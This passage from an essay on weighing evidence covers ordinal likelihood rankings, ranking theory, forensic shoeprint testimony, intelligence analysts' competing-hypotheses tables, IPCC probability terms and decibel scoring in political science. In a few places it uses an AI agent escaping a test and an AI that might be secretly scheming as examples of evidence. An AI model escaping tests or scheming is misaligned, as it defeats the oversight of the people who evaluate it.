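The combining rule replaces addition, and the chaining rule replaces multiplication. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf apply both rules to two rankings. The first ranks likelihoods and is the same for everyone. The second ranks one person's beliefs, including her beliefs about the hypotheses, and must order likelihoods the same way as the first. This matches the coin example, where two people agreed about the likelihoods and disagreed about the priors.

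Rules like these don't guarantee that any numbers fit the ranking. Suppose that exactly one of five horses, A to E, will win a race, and that someone makes these four judgments:

| More probable winner | Less probable winner |
|---|---|
| A | B or D |
| C or D | A or B |
| B or E | A or D |
| A, B or D | C or E |

No single line looks strange, but no probabilities for the horses can satisfy all four. A, B and D each appear twice in each column, and C and E each appear once, so the two columns must have the same total. Yet if every entry on the left were greater than the one beside it, the left column would have the greater total. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg discovered in 1959 that a complete ranking can contain these four judgments and still obey all of de Finetti's rules.

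Someone could easily take money from this person by giving her four tickets that pay out on the events in the right-hand column, then charging her a penny to swap each for a ticket on the event beside it. She should accept all four swaps, which would leave her with the same bets on each horse as before and four pence less.

If there are finitely many outcomes and the ranking is complete, numbers fit it if and only if no set of judgments balances in this way. Usually many sets of numbers then fit. We can narrow them down by comparing events with tosses of a fair coin. An event that is more probable than three heads in a row but less probable than two has a probability between 1/8 and 1/4, and longer runs of tosses give a finer scale. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf object that such proofs need very many comparisons, which real people typically can't provide. Their own rules don't require so many, so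 their theorems apply even to people whose judgments no numbers fit.

### The direction of support

Suppose h and r are simple hypotheses, and e is more probable given h than given r. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf prove that everyone whose beliefs obey the rules must become more confident in h relative to r on learning e, unless they had already ruled out one of the hypotheses. The converse also holds, so the weak law of likelihood holds without numbers.

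We can see why by assuming that either h or r is true. There are then two ways to calculate the probability that h is true and e happens. We can multiply the probability of h by the probability of e given h, or multiply the probability of e by the probability of h given e. The two products must be equal. So if e is more probable given h than it is when we know only that h or r is true, h must be more probable after we learn e than before.

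The condition for agreement about composite hypotheses also applies without numbers. If every version of h makes e at least as probable as every version of r does, then nobody's confidence in h relative to r should fall. To prove that people can disagree whenever this condition fails, Mayo-Wilson and Saraf must also assume that the ranking of likelihoods leaves people free to put all their belief in whichever versions they like. They expect this assumption to follow from the rules but have not proved it.

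The condition doesn't hold in either direction for the AI agent that broke out of a test, so ranking likelihoods without numbers doesn't settle the argument between Nina and Paul.

### When two results are equally good evidence

With eight heads in ten tosses, it made no difference whether we knew the total or the exact sequence, because the factor of 45 cancelled. The *likelihood principle* generalizes this. Two results are equivalent as evidence if the likelihood of one is the same multiple of the likelihood of the other under every hypothesis.

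Mayo-Wilson and Saraf express "a fixed multiple" without arithmetic by using an urn that is one of two types. In each case we draw a ball, put it back and draw again.

| Balls out of 100 | Blue | White | Cyan | Cobalt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 15 | 30 | 50 | 5 |
| Type 2 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 50 |

Blue is half as probable as white in both types, so either colour favours type 1 by 1.5 to 1. We can express this as a ranking. Blue is exactly as probable as white followed by cyan in type 1, and as white followed by cobalt in type 2. Cyan in type 1 and cobalt in type 2 are also equally probable, and neither depends on the first draw. These are all judgments that two things are equally probable, and they alone imply that blue and white are equivalent as evidence.

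In their first paper, Mayo-Wilson and Saraf showed only that such judgments are sufficient for equivalence. In the later version, they find a condition that is also necessary, assuming a fair random choice between two experiments is always possible. Suppose someone picks one of two experiments at random, runs it, and reports only that one of two particular results occurred. The two results are equivalent if learning which one occurred could never tell us anything more about the hypotheses, whatever the chances of picking each experiment.

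This has a controversial consequence for medical trials. Suppose 94% of cancer patients survive for three months on the usual treatment, and doctors try a new one. One team plans to treat 100 patients, and another plans to continue until two have died. Both teams treat 100 patients, two of whom die, including the last one. If the new treatment has a survival rate of s, the probability of that exact record is s^98 × (1 − s)^2 for both teams. Many frequentist statisticians nevertheless think the second team has better evidence. If the new treatment is no better than the old one, the first team had a 5.7% chance of seeing two deaths or fewer, while the second had less than a 2% chance of reaching 100 patients. With the usual cutoff of 5%, only the second result is significant.

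Mayo-Wilson and Saraf prove that the two records are equivalent even for people who only rank likelihoods, as long as the decision to stop depends only on the data so far. So critics can't avoid this conclusion by rejecting numerical priors alone. By the same reasoning, a researcher who keeps testing an AI agent until it escapes has as good evidence as one who planned the same number of tests, provided both report every test.

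### Why a ranking doesn't give the strength of evidence

Under the strong law of likelihood, we compare the strength of two pieces of evidence by comparing two likelihood ratios, which takes only four numbers. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf show that knowing the order of those numbers isn't enough. Their example uses urns that hold 200 balls each. The contents of the type 2 urns differ slightly between two experiments, and the balls not listed are black.

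| Balls out of 200 | Red | White | Cobalt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, both experiments | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| Type 2, first experiment | 20 | 9 | 100 |
| Type 2, second experiment | 20 | 11 | 100 |

In both experiments, white from type 1 is the least probable, followed by red from type 1, white from type 2 and red from type 2. Red favours type 2 by 10 to 1 in both experiments, but white favours it by 9 to 1 in the first and 11 to 1 in the second. So red is the stronger evidence in the first experiment and white in the second, even though the four likelihoods are in the same order.

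Half the balls in each type of urn are cobalt, so drawing one is no evidence about the urn's type, but the cobalt balls let us tell the two experiments apart. If the urn is type 1, red followed by cobalt is exactly as probable as white. If it is type 2, red followed by cobalt is more probable than white in the first experiment and less probable in the second. Richard Royall, who defended the law of likelihood, thought it a virtue that the law lets us ignore results that did not occur. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf reply that someone who only ranks likelihoods can't ignore them, because the strength of red as evidence may depend on how it compares with results involving cobalt.

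In principle, we could use the same trick with any evidence by tossing a fair coin next to it. But we would then have to judge whether, say, an escape together with a head is more probable than some other event. That means judging whether the escape is more than twice as probable as that event, which is a numerical judgment.

Mayo-Wilson and Saraf go further and argue that two pieces of evidence can be incomparable in strength, even if h and r are both simple. They describe two experiments with the same three possible results:

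| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given h, experiment A | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.965 |
| Given h, experiment B | 0.04 | 0.015 | 0.945 |
| Given r, both experiments | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.985 |

Result 2 favours h by 3 to 1 in both experiments. Result 1 favours it by 2 to 1 in experiment A and 4 to 1 in experiment B. Yet if we rank the results by likelihood under each hypothesis, including combinations such as "result 1 or 2", we get the same order in both experiments, with the same ties. So they conclude that someone who has only the ranking can't regard either result as stronger evidence for h.

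That conclusion seems too strong, because this ranking leaves out a comparison that their rules allow. Suppose we learn only that the experiment gave result 1 or result 2. In experiment A, the probability that it was result 1 is then 57% given h and 67% given r. In experiment B, it is 73% given h and 67% given r. So result 1 is then more probable given r in experiment A, and more probable given h in experiment B. That comparison determines which result is stronger evidence for h, so the two results are incomparable only for someone who can't make it. Interviewers might well be able to make it for two programming tasks, but it is much harder for two events in the history of AI and a hypothesis as broad as extinction.

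Ranking both the likelihoods and the priors correctly doesn't settle what to believe. Suppose a coin has one of two biases, and someone thinks the second is more probable. The coin lands heads, which is more likely under the first bias. If her prior probability for the first bias was 0.49, and heads had a probability of 0.99 under the first and 0.01 under the second, she should now be 99% confident in the first. If her prior for the first was 0.01, and heads had a probability of 0.51 under the first and 0.49 under the second, she should still be 99% confident in the second, even though the rankings are the same in both cases.

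### Why rankings do not add up

The most serious problem appears when we have several pieces of evidence, as we do for AI. Let e1 and e2 be two observations that are independent once we know whether h is true. Everyone agrees that e1 given h is the most probable, followed by e2 given not-h, e1 given not-h, and e2 given h. So e1 favours h and e2 favours not-h. Here are two sets of numbers that fit this ranking:

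| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| P(e1 given h) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| P(e2 given not-h) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| P(e1 given not-h) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| P(e2 given h) | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| Likelihood ratio of e1 | 3 | 9 |
| Likelihood ratio of e2 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Combined ratio | 0.75 | 2.0 |

Together, the two observations favour not-h with the first set of numbers and favour h by 2 to 1 with the second. So two people could agree on the ranking of all four likelihoods, and on which hypothesis each observation favours, but draw opposite conclusions from the two observations combined.

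A ranking of the four likelihoods is sometimes enough to settle which hypothesis e1 and e2 together favour. There are six ways to order the likelihoods so that e1 favours h and e2 favours not-h. In one of them, the likelihoods of e1 are the highest and the lowest, so they lie further apart than those of e2 whatever the numbers are, and the pair must favour h. In another, the likelihoods of e2 are the highest and the lowest, and the pair must favour not-h. The other four orders are compatible with either conclusion.

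Someone with a complete ranking will also have an opinion about whether "e1 and e2" is more probable given h or given not-h. But she can't derive it from her opinions about e1 and e2 separately, so she has to judge the pair directly. With twenty pieces of evidence, she would have to judge all twenty at once, and breaking the evidence into parts would no longer help her.

Knowing which pieces of evidence are stronger is not enough either. If e1 favours h more strongly than e2 favours not-h, then the pair favours h. But if a third observation also favours not-h, again less strongly than e1 favours h, the two weaker observations may or may not outweigh e1. Likelihood ratios of 9, 1/2 and 1/2 combine to 2.25, which favours h, while ratios of 9, 1/5 and 1/5 combine to 0.36, which favours not-h.

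Many philosophers treat two measures of support as equivalent if they put all cases in the same order, as the likelihood ratio and its logarithm do. In *Confirmation and the Ordinal Equivalence Thesis* (2019), Olav Vassend objects that if only the order matters, nobody can determine whether evidence *substantially* favours a hypothesis. Royall called a likelihood ratio of 8 pretty strong evidence, but a ranking alone cannot show whether evidence meets such a threshold, and even the highest-ranked evidence might be very weak.

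Vassend also points out that averages depend on more than the order of the values. Suppose we must choose between two tests of h. If h is true, the first test is certain to give a ratio of 4, while the second is equally likely to give a ratio of 1 or 9. The average ratio is 4 for the first test and 5 for the second, so the second looks better. If we average decibels instead, the first test scores 6.0 and the second 4.8, so the first looks better. Someone who regards the two scales as equivalent has no way to choose between these answers.

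If we reject the thesis, people's beliefs would apparently need a very fine numerical structure, which the move to rankings was meant to avoid. Vassend suggests making the requirement conditional, so that anyone who wants to draw conclusions of these kinds needs more than a ranking. That seems right, and a debate about whether AI will cause extinction requires such conclusions, because the evidence is mixed and people want to know what it supports overall.

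### Agreeing on direction as evidence accumulates

People who assign different likelihoods may still come to agree if they gather enough evidence. Hawthorne's *Inductive Logic* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) gives a condition for this, called *directional agreement*. Two people satisfy it if every possible sequence of results that favours h for one of them also favours h for the other, and likewise for r. Each likelihood ratio must also be close to 1 for both of them or far from 1 for both.

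This condition is demanding because it applies to sequences of evidence. The two people in the last example don't satisfy it, because they agreed about the direction of e1 and of e2 but not about the direction of the two together. The requirement about ratios close to 1 also goes beyond a ranking, since it concerns how large the ratios are.

The condition has strong consequences when it holds. Hawthorne first proves a theorem about a single person. If two hypotheses give different probabilities to at least one possible result of an observation, the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio is greater than zero in favour of whichever hypothesis is true. For independent observations the logarithms add up, so a long enough series will very probably favour the true hypothesis by a large ratio. With the coin that lands heads 80% of the time, each toss adds 0.84 decibels on average in favour of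 that bias over fairness. After 100 tosses the expected total is 84 decibels, or more than 200 million to 1.

The proof applies to each person separately, using whatever likelihoods they have, so the likelihoods don't need to be objective or shared. Directional agreement ensures that everyone ends up favouring the same hypothesis, although some may take longer than others.

Hawthorne illustrates part of the theorem with proton decay. One theory implies that protons very rarely decay and another that they never do, so a single confirmed decay refutes the second theory. If the first theory is true and each observation has at least a 10% chance of detecting a decay, 19 observations have at least an 86% chance of detecting one. A more pessimistic physicist, who thinks the chance is only 2% per observation, would need about 100 observations for the same chance of success. But she and a physicist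 who accepts the 10% figure agree that a decay would refute the second theory and that each failure to detect one slightly supports it, so they don't need to settle their disagreement about the detector.

The result is different when people interpret the same event in opposite ways. The two people introduced earlier each started with a 50% probability of an AI catastrophe and then learned that an AI had found many unknown security flaws. One thought this discovery was twice as probable if catastrophe was coming as if it was not, and the other thought it was half as probable. If nine more such discoveries follow and both people treat all ten as independent, the first person's odds on catastrophe rise to about 1,000 to 1, and the second's fall to about 1 to 1,000. Hawthorne's theorem still applies to each of them, but they reach opposite conclusions.

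Moreover, no number of further discoveries can show which of them is right. Both expect discoveries to be frequent in one kind of future and rare in another, at the same rates, and they differ only in which kind they call a catastrophe. So they make the same predictions about discoveries at every stage. To make progress, they would need evidence about the mechanism, such as whether governments tighten their controls after such a discovery.

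### Grades of disbelief

*Ranking theory*, which the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed in the 1980s, lies between bare rankings and probabilities. In its usual form, it describes how firmly someone disbelieves a claim with a whole number. A claim that she doesn't disbelieve at all has grade 0, and higher numbers mean firmer disbelief. She believes a claim if she disbelieves its negation to at least grade 1. Writing D for the grade of disbelief, the two main rules are

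D(A and B) = D(A) + D(B given A)

D(A or B) = the smaller of D(A) and D(B)

Grades therefore add where probabilities multiply, much like logarithms. Suppose someone's grades for the two earlier observations are 0 for e1 given h, 1 for e2 given not-h, 2 for e1 given not-h, and 4 for e2 given h. A higher grade means a lower probability, so this is the same order as before. The pair of observations has grade 0 + 4 = 4 given h and 2 + 1 = 3 given not-h, so it favours not-h by one grade. If the grades are 0, 2, 3 and 4 instead, the totals are 4 and 5, and the pair favours h by one grade. Both sets of grades have the same order, so the order alone does not determine which hypothesis the pair favours, but the grades do.

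Ranking theory also deals sensibly with composite hypotheses. To find the grade of e given h, we take each version of h, add the grade of that version given h to the grade of e given that version, and keep the smallest total. A version that makes e certain can therefore still have a high total if it is far-fetched. For example, the hidden mechanism that forced exactly eight heads no longer gives "the coin is not fair" much of an advantage, because most people firmly disbelieve in such mechanisms.

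However, the theory ignores small differences. Suppose one grade stands for a factor of ten in probability, and we round down to whole grades. Eight heads and two tails favour the biased coin by 6.9 to 1. But each single toss is probable enough to have grade 0 with either coin, so the grades of the tosses always add up to 0. After ten such batches, the true likelihood ratio is over 200 million, and the grades still show no support. This could be a serious fault if the case for or against an AI catastrophe consists of many weak pieces of evidence.

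It is also unclear where the grades should come from. For asteroids, scientists could calculate probabilities and round their logarithms to get grades, but the probabilities would already be better than the grades. Matthias Hild and Spohn proposed deriving the grades from how a person gives up her beliefs. We ask her which beliefs she would keep if she had to abandon one, then another, and so on. They proved that enough answers determine all her grades, apart from the choice of unit.

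This shows that grades can be more than arbitrary labels. But the method measures how firmly one person holds her beliefs, not whether her grade for an agent's escape given extinction is correct or whether anyone else should share it. Since the unit is arbitrary, one person's grade 3 may not mean the same as another's.

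## Verbal scales and evidence tables in practice

Forensic scientists, intelligence analysts, climate scientists and political scientists often have to grade evidence without a model that gives its probability. Each profession has its own procedure, and researchers have tested whether some of them work.

### A shoeprint in court

In the English murder case R v T, marks at the crime scene resembled the soles of the defendant's Nike trainers. An expert from the Forensic Science Service (FSS), which examined evidence for the police, reported "a moderate degree of scientific support" for the claim that those trainers had made the marks. Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues (2011) explain in *Forensic Science Evidence in Question* how he arrived at this phrase.

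He compared the probability of each matching feature if T's trainers had made the marks with its probability if other shoes had. A fifth of the shoes the FSS had examined had the same sole pattern, so the pattern had a likelihood ratio of 1/0.2, or 5. He assumed that half of the relevant trainers would show similar wear, which gave a ratio of 2. Multiplying these by the ratios for size and damage gave about 100. The FSS used a scale to turn such ratios into words, which it thought juries would understand more easily. A ratio between 10 and 100 was "moderate support", and a slightly larger one would have been "moderately strong".

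The jury heard the phrase without the calculation. In 2010 the Court of Appeal overturned T's conviction, partly because the expert had not disclosed his reasoning and had quoted quite different figures under cross-examination. Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with this sole pattern over a decade, about 3% of them in T's size, and people in the UK had bought about 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven years. If we ignore the difference between the two periods, about one pair in 13,000 would match in pattern and size. That would make the ratio for those two features about 13,000, compared with roughly 50 in the expert's calculation.

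The court went further and said that experts should not use likelihood ratios for footwear, because the data were too poor. It complained that the FSS's database held only 8,122 shoes, while some 42 million are sold every year. But 8,122 shoes are enough to estimate a ratio closely if they are chosen at random. If a fifth of them have a certain pattern, the true share is very probably between 19% and 21%, which puts the ratio between 4.8 and 5.3.

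The choice of which shoes to include in the database matters much more. "Somebody else's shoes made the marks" is a composite hypothesis, and its likelihood depends on who else might have been there. Redmayne and colleagues point out that the FSS's shoes belonged to people suspected of crimes, who may resemble the other possible culprits more closely than the average shoe buyer does. A later article, *How to assign a likelihood ratio in a footwear mark case* (2012), is largely about this choice.

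The expert's decision to give damage a ratio of exactly 1 was also questionable. According to the Open University, the damage visible in the marks did not correspond to T's trainers, so it should have counted in his favour, with a ratio below 1. A ratio of 0.1, for instance, would have reduced the total from 100 to 10, the lowest value that still counts as moderate support. The jury could not have noticed any of this from the word "moderate".

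### Whose likelihood ratio is it?

Suppose a juror knows that T's trainers were especially popular in the neighbourhood where the murder happened. She might think that half of the other possible culprits wore that pattern. Her ratio for the pattern would then be 2, and her total would be 40.

Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, raised this problem in 2017. Under Bayes' theorem, a person multiplies her prior odds by her own likelihood ratio, not someone else's. Forensic scientists who defend likelihood ratios reply that the expert gives an informed opinion, which the court can question. Both points seem right, but the court can question the opinion only if it sees what went into it. If a juror knows that the expert used 0.2 for the pattern, she can replace it with 0.5, but she can't make that change if she hears only "moderate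 support".

Redmayne and colleagues make a similar argument for keeping the numbers. If each feature has its own ratio, another expert can check each ratio separately, as happened in T's case. Without numbers, one expert's "moderate" might be another's "very strong". In *Evidence evaluation* (2011), forensic scientists responding to the judgment also warn that parts of it could harm their field.

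English courts continued to allow verbal scales. *Going South with Shoeprint Testimony* (2012) describes a later appeal, R v South, which indicates that an expert may give the verbal equivalent of a likelihood ratio if he doesn't call it "scientific". He may also say how probable it is that a shoe made a mark, if he relies only on personal experience rather than systematically collected data. This seems backwards, because it lets an expert say more when his opinion is harder to check.

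Jurors also can't reliably combine verbal ratings, because two independent pieces of "moderate" evidence can have a combined likelihood ratio anywhere from 100 to 10,000. In experiments by the psychologist Kristy Martire and colleagues, people who read that forensic evidence gave weak support to the prosecution often treated it as evidence for the defence. They made this mistake less often when they saw a number.

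### "Could have" and "consistent with"

In R v T, the Court of Appeal suggested that experts could often just say that a shoe "could have made" the mark, and considered this more precise than "moderate support". Redmayne and colleagues object that any number of other shoes could have made it too. They also worry that jurors will hear "could have" as "probably did", assuming that the prosecution wouldn't mention the fact unless it mattered.

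Something like this seems to have happened to Barry George, whom a jury convicted of murdering the television presenter Jill Dando. The police had found a particle of firearm residue in his pocket. On appeal, it emerged that the particle was as likely to be there if he had not fired the gun as if he had, so the likelihood ratio was 1. An expert could still have said truthfully that the particle "could have come" from the murder weapon.

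"Consistent with" is misleading in the same way. If e is consistent with h, then P(e given h) is not zero, or at least not very small. But whether e supports h also depends on P(e given r), so e can be consistent with h without supporting it, and can even support r.

### Heuer's table

Intelligence analysts use these words in a more systematic way. Richards Heuer of the CIA designed the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, or ACH, to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that fits their favourite explanation. American and British intelligence manuals recommend it. The main steps are:

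1. List hypotheses that exclude each other and cover all the possibilities.
2. List the relevant evidence.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and mark in each cell how consistent the two are.
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to distinguish the hypotheses.
5. Add up the "inconsistent" marks in each column, ignoring the "consistent" ones. The hypothesis with the lowest total is the most probable.
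6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items, and list future events that would confirm or undermine it.

Heuer ignored the "consistent" marks because he thought evidence can refute a hypothesis but can't confirm it. This makes sense if a hypothesis rules the evidence out completely, but few hypotheses analysts consider do that.

Suppose an army gathers near a border, and an analyst wants to know whether it is planning an invasion or an exercise. The probabilities in this table are invented, and we assume the three observations are independent under each hypothesis.

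| Evidence | P(e given invasion) | P(e given exercise) | Mark for invasion | Mark for exercise | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks move to the border | 0.9 | 0.9 | Consistent | Consistent | 1 |
| Blood supplies arrive | 0.6 | 0.06 | Consistent | Consistent | 10 |
| Some officers go on leave | 0.2 | 0.5 | Inconsistent | Consistent | 0.4 |

Under ACH, an exercise is the better explanation because it has no inconsistent marks and invasion has one. But the likelihood ratios multiply to 4 in favour of invasion. The analyst reasonably marked the blood supplies as consistent with an exercise, since a realistic exercise might well include them, but they are ten times as probable before an invasion. In step 4 she might even delete this row because both marks are the same, although it contains her strongest evidence.

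A finer scale of marks would help a little but would not solve the problem, because the marks only rank the evidence, and a ranking is usually not enough to combine several pieces of evidence. The meaning of the marks is also unclear. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) point out in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that some analysts might take "consistent" to refer to the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, and others to the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

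British Defence Intelligence has a version that avoids this confusion. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, report that analysts following its handbook ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, score the answer from 0 (less than 10%) to 4 (more than 75%), and add up the scores for each hypothesis. This is the right question, but the scores should not be added. Suppose two independent observations have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.01 under one hypothesis, and 0.2 each under another. The first hypothesis scores 4 + 0 and the second 1 + 1, so the first has the higher total even though the two observations together are five times as probable under the second.

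### Trials of the method

Dhami and colleagues randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to receive half a day's training in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and use it, or to work as they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and how common each of 12 characteristics was among its members. Assuming the characteristics are independent, the right answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

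Nine of the 25 analysts with ACH (36%) chose the right tribe, as did eight of the 24 analysts without it who gave an answer (33%). Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

The tribes' sizes mattered because the man's characteristics were about equally probable for an Acanda and a Conda, but the Acanda made up only 5% of the population and the Conda 30%. Only three of the analysts with ACH took the sizes into account, compared with 13 of those without it. This is not surprising, because ACH has no step for prior probabilities.

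Twenty of the analysts using ACH considered which evidence could distinguish the tribes, compared with eight in the other group. They also rated the usefulness of each characteristic much more accurately. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a standard measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the other group. But this did not make their conclusions more accurate. Nine of the 25 reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own table, and just five followed the instruction to count only inconsistent evidence.

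Because real intelligence work is much messier than a puzzle about tribes, Karvetski and Mandel gave their 227 participants, Canadian graduates recruited online, more realistic evidence. In each of six cases, the participants had to decide whether a suspect was a gang member or a street artist. For example, he might be "likely" to be a street artist according to a background check, but a gang member according to a "completely reliable" informant.

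Before seeing the cases, each participant stated what probability they took each of these expressions to mean. The researchers could then compare each person's conclusions with what that person's own numbers implied. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75%, a completely reliable informant to be right 95% of the time, and an informant of unknown reliability to be right 55% of the time. If the background check and the unknown informant both point to a street artist and the reliable informant points to a gang member, that person should put the probability of a gang member at 84%.

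ACH had no advantage on any of the tests. With or without it, people changed their minds less than they should have, given their own numbers. They also saw pairs of cases with the same evidence but the two hypotheses swapped, so they should have swapped their probabilities too. On average they were 22 percentage points off with ACH and 18 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Those who used ACH also tended to treat evidence that favoured neither hypothesis as if it favoured one.

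Older experiments are less informative because they were small. Dhami and colleagues describe a 24-person experiment by Lehner and colleagues in which ACH reduced bias among people without experience of intelligence analysis but not among people with it. In another, all nine groups of three students used ACH, so the experiment had no comparison group. Karvetski and Mandel report that a 2019 study by Whitesmith found no reduction in confirmation bias. In a 2020 experiment, people using ACH treated two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent, and did so more when the overlap was easier to see.

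Listing rival explanations may still be useful. In the two larger trials, the researchers gave everyone the list of hypotheses, including those who did not use ACH. Of the 25 British analysts without ACH, 16 also chose to draw a table of hypotheses and evidence. The trials therefore provide little evidence about whether ACH helps someone who would otherwise have thought of only one explanation. They do give good reason to doubt that adding up the marks improves the conclusion.

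### Confidence and probability in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses two scales. The first is for *confidence*. Its authors judge whether the evidence for a finding is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement is low, medium or high, and combine these into a level of confidence from very low to very high. The second is for the probability of an outcome:

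| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC calls this its likelihood scale, but the probabilities are those of outcomes and not of evidence given a hypothesis.

The IPCC's 2021 report estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, and labels this estimate "high confidence". "Likely" means that the true value has at least a 66% chance of lying in the range. "High confidence" describes the evidence behind the estimate.

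The separation is useful because the same probability can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Someone who knows nothing about a coin may give heads a probability of 50%, and so may someone who has tossed it 10,000 times. The separation also lets the IPCC report how much evidence there is when it can't justify a probability.

But neither scale measures support. A lot of high-quality evidence can be equally probable under two hypotheses, such as good test results from an AI that might be honest or scheming. Agreement among research groups also adds little support if they all rely on the same assumption.

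Readers often misunderstand the words as well. Karvetski and Mandel cite work by Mosteller and Youtz in which people put "very likely" at 82% on average and "likely" at 69%. In an IPCC report, 82% would be too low for "very likely". A 2014 study by David Budescu and colleagues tested sentences from IPCC reports on members of the public in 24 countries. Readers generally placed the probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their readings were closer to the intended ones when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the word.

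This error is especially a problem for unlikely disasters. The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of at most 10%, but readers who interpret the phrase as closer to 50% will think the probability is higher than that. The official ranges also overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". A reader who sees only "likely" may wrongly infer that the IPCC had ruled out "very likely".

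### How loudly does the evidence speak?

Political scientists often have to explain a single decision from letters, interviews and news reports. Tasha Fairfield, a political scientist, and Andrew Charman, a physicist, propose that such researchers estimate likelihood ratios directly. Following *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis* (2025), the researcher imagines a world in which one hypothesis is true, judges how surprising the evidence would be there, and then does the same for the rival hypothesis. The researcher explains the comparison in words and then expresses it as a number of decibels, where ten decibels stand for a likelihood ratio of 10.

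One of Fairfield and Charman's examples concerns why countries adopt climate policies. One theory is that countries act when they can rely on others to act too, and another is that domestic politics decides. In Australia, John Howard's government refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, an international climate treaty, and pointed out that the United States had not joined it. That statement is consistent with both theories, because a pro-business government might use the United States as an excuse. But such a government could have given many other excuses, such as the cost of energy, while the first theory specifically predicts a complaint about countries that don't take part. The evidence therefore favours the first theory, though they think only weakly to moderately.

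In 2007 a Labor government took office and ratified the treaty, even though the United States was still outside it. That would be quite surprising under the first theory but expected under the second, so they judge it strong evidence for domestic politics.

Researchers rarely compare how expected the evidence is under rival explanations. Fairfield and Charman found 56 relevant articles published since 2015 in two leading journals of environmental politics. Only ten contained some attempt to test rival explanations against concrete evidence, and none included this comparison.

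Fairfield and Charman's longest example is about why large oil companies supported carbon pricing. Vormedal and colleagues had argued that the companies wanted an advantage for their natural gas, which emits less carbon than coal. The rival explanation is that the companies were hedging by accepting a moderate policy to avoid a harsher one. Fairfield and Charman weighed the evidence as follows; the last column converts their decibels into ratios.

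| Evidence | Favours | Decibels | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| European companies ask for a carbon price before the 2015 Paris climate summit and mention their growing share of gas | Advantage | 4 | 2.5 |
| Exxon and Chevron urge President Trump to stay in the Paris Agreement | Advantage | 3 | 2 |
| Four companies back a US carbon tax that would replace federal rules and, in the initial plan, protect them from lawsuits | Hedging | 12 | 16 |
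| Companies tell investors that they expect gas to replace coal, and one links this to a higher carbon price | Advantage | 7 | 5 |
| Total | Advantage | 2 | 1.6 |

Earlier research had mostly explained such support as hedging, so they started with 6 decibels in favour of that explanation. The evidence lowered this to 4 decibels, or odds of about 2.5 to 1 for hedging, whereas Vormedal and colleagues had concluded that hedging was unlikely.

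The exercise also revealed two problems that a table of "consistent" marks would have hidden. The original article implied that a letter from Exxon had mentioned a boost for gas, which would have been stronger evidence for the advantage explanation, but Fairfield and Charman could not find any such mention in the sources the article cited. They also noticed that the companies' appeal to Trump fits the hedging hypothesis well if "hedging" includes protection against laws that a future government might pass, but less well if it covers only laws under discussion at the time. So they had to make the hypothesis more specific before weighing the evidence, just as we had to specify the bias of a coin.

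### Is the precision real?

An obvious objection is that nobody can tell whether a letter from an oil company is worth 3 decibels or 6. In 2021, the political scientist Sherry Zaks objected more broadly, arguing that Bayesian reasoning in case studies, in its current form, introduces more bias than it corrects.

Fairfield and Charman admit that the numbers involve "some subjectivity and arbitrariness", but argue that anyone who draws a conclusion from mixed evidence is already weighing it, and that numbers let readers see how. Two scholars may both say that some evidence "moderately" favours a hypothesis when one means 8 decibels and the other 18. If they state their numbers, they can discuss why they differ. When a number is especially hard to choose, researchers can give a range or show how the result changes with a different number.

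This is a good defence of writing the numbers down, but it doesn't show that the total is accurate. Fairfield and Charman expect some of the arbitrariness to average out over many pieces of evidence. Errors in opposite directions do cancel, but the remaining error in the total still tends to grow as we add more items. Suppose each of the four figures for the oil companies is typically wrong by 3 decibels, and the errors are independent. The total is then typically wrong by 6 decibels, which is three times the total. If all four errors pointed the same way, the true ratio could be as high as 25 to 1 for the advantage explanation or 10 to 1 for hedging. And if a researcher generally prefers one explanation, her errors will point the same way and won't cancel.

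The conclusion still holds in this case, because Fairfield and Charman conclude only that the evidence hardly changes the odds and that researchers should collect more. The problem would be more serious if someone reported a total of 5 decibels as a discovery.

They also suggest listening to sounds of different volumes to get a feel for the scale. This might make people more consistent, but loudness is a poor guide to odds. A sound that is 20 decibels higher seems about four times as loud, while 20 decibels of evidence multiplies the odds by 100. Someone judging by ear could easily assign too few decibels to strong evidence or too many to weak evidence.

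### What is worth copying

The most useful part of these procedures is asking how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. This would have shown that the particle in Barry George's pocket was worthless as evidence, and it did show that Howard's excuse favoured one theory even though it fitted both. ACH also includes rival hypotheses, but it replaces this question with a mark that can mean several things. The IPCC's two scales omit the question.

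The question works only if the rival hypotheses are specific enough for someone to imagine what would happen if each were true. For this reason, Fairfield and Charman chose one theory of domestic politics instead of a whole family of theories. Their result is therefore about that theory, and another theory in the family might have made the same evidence more or less surprising.

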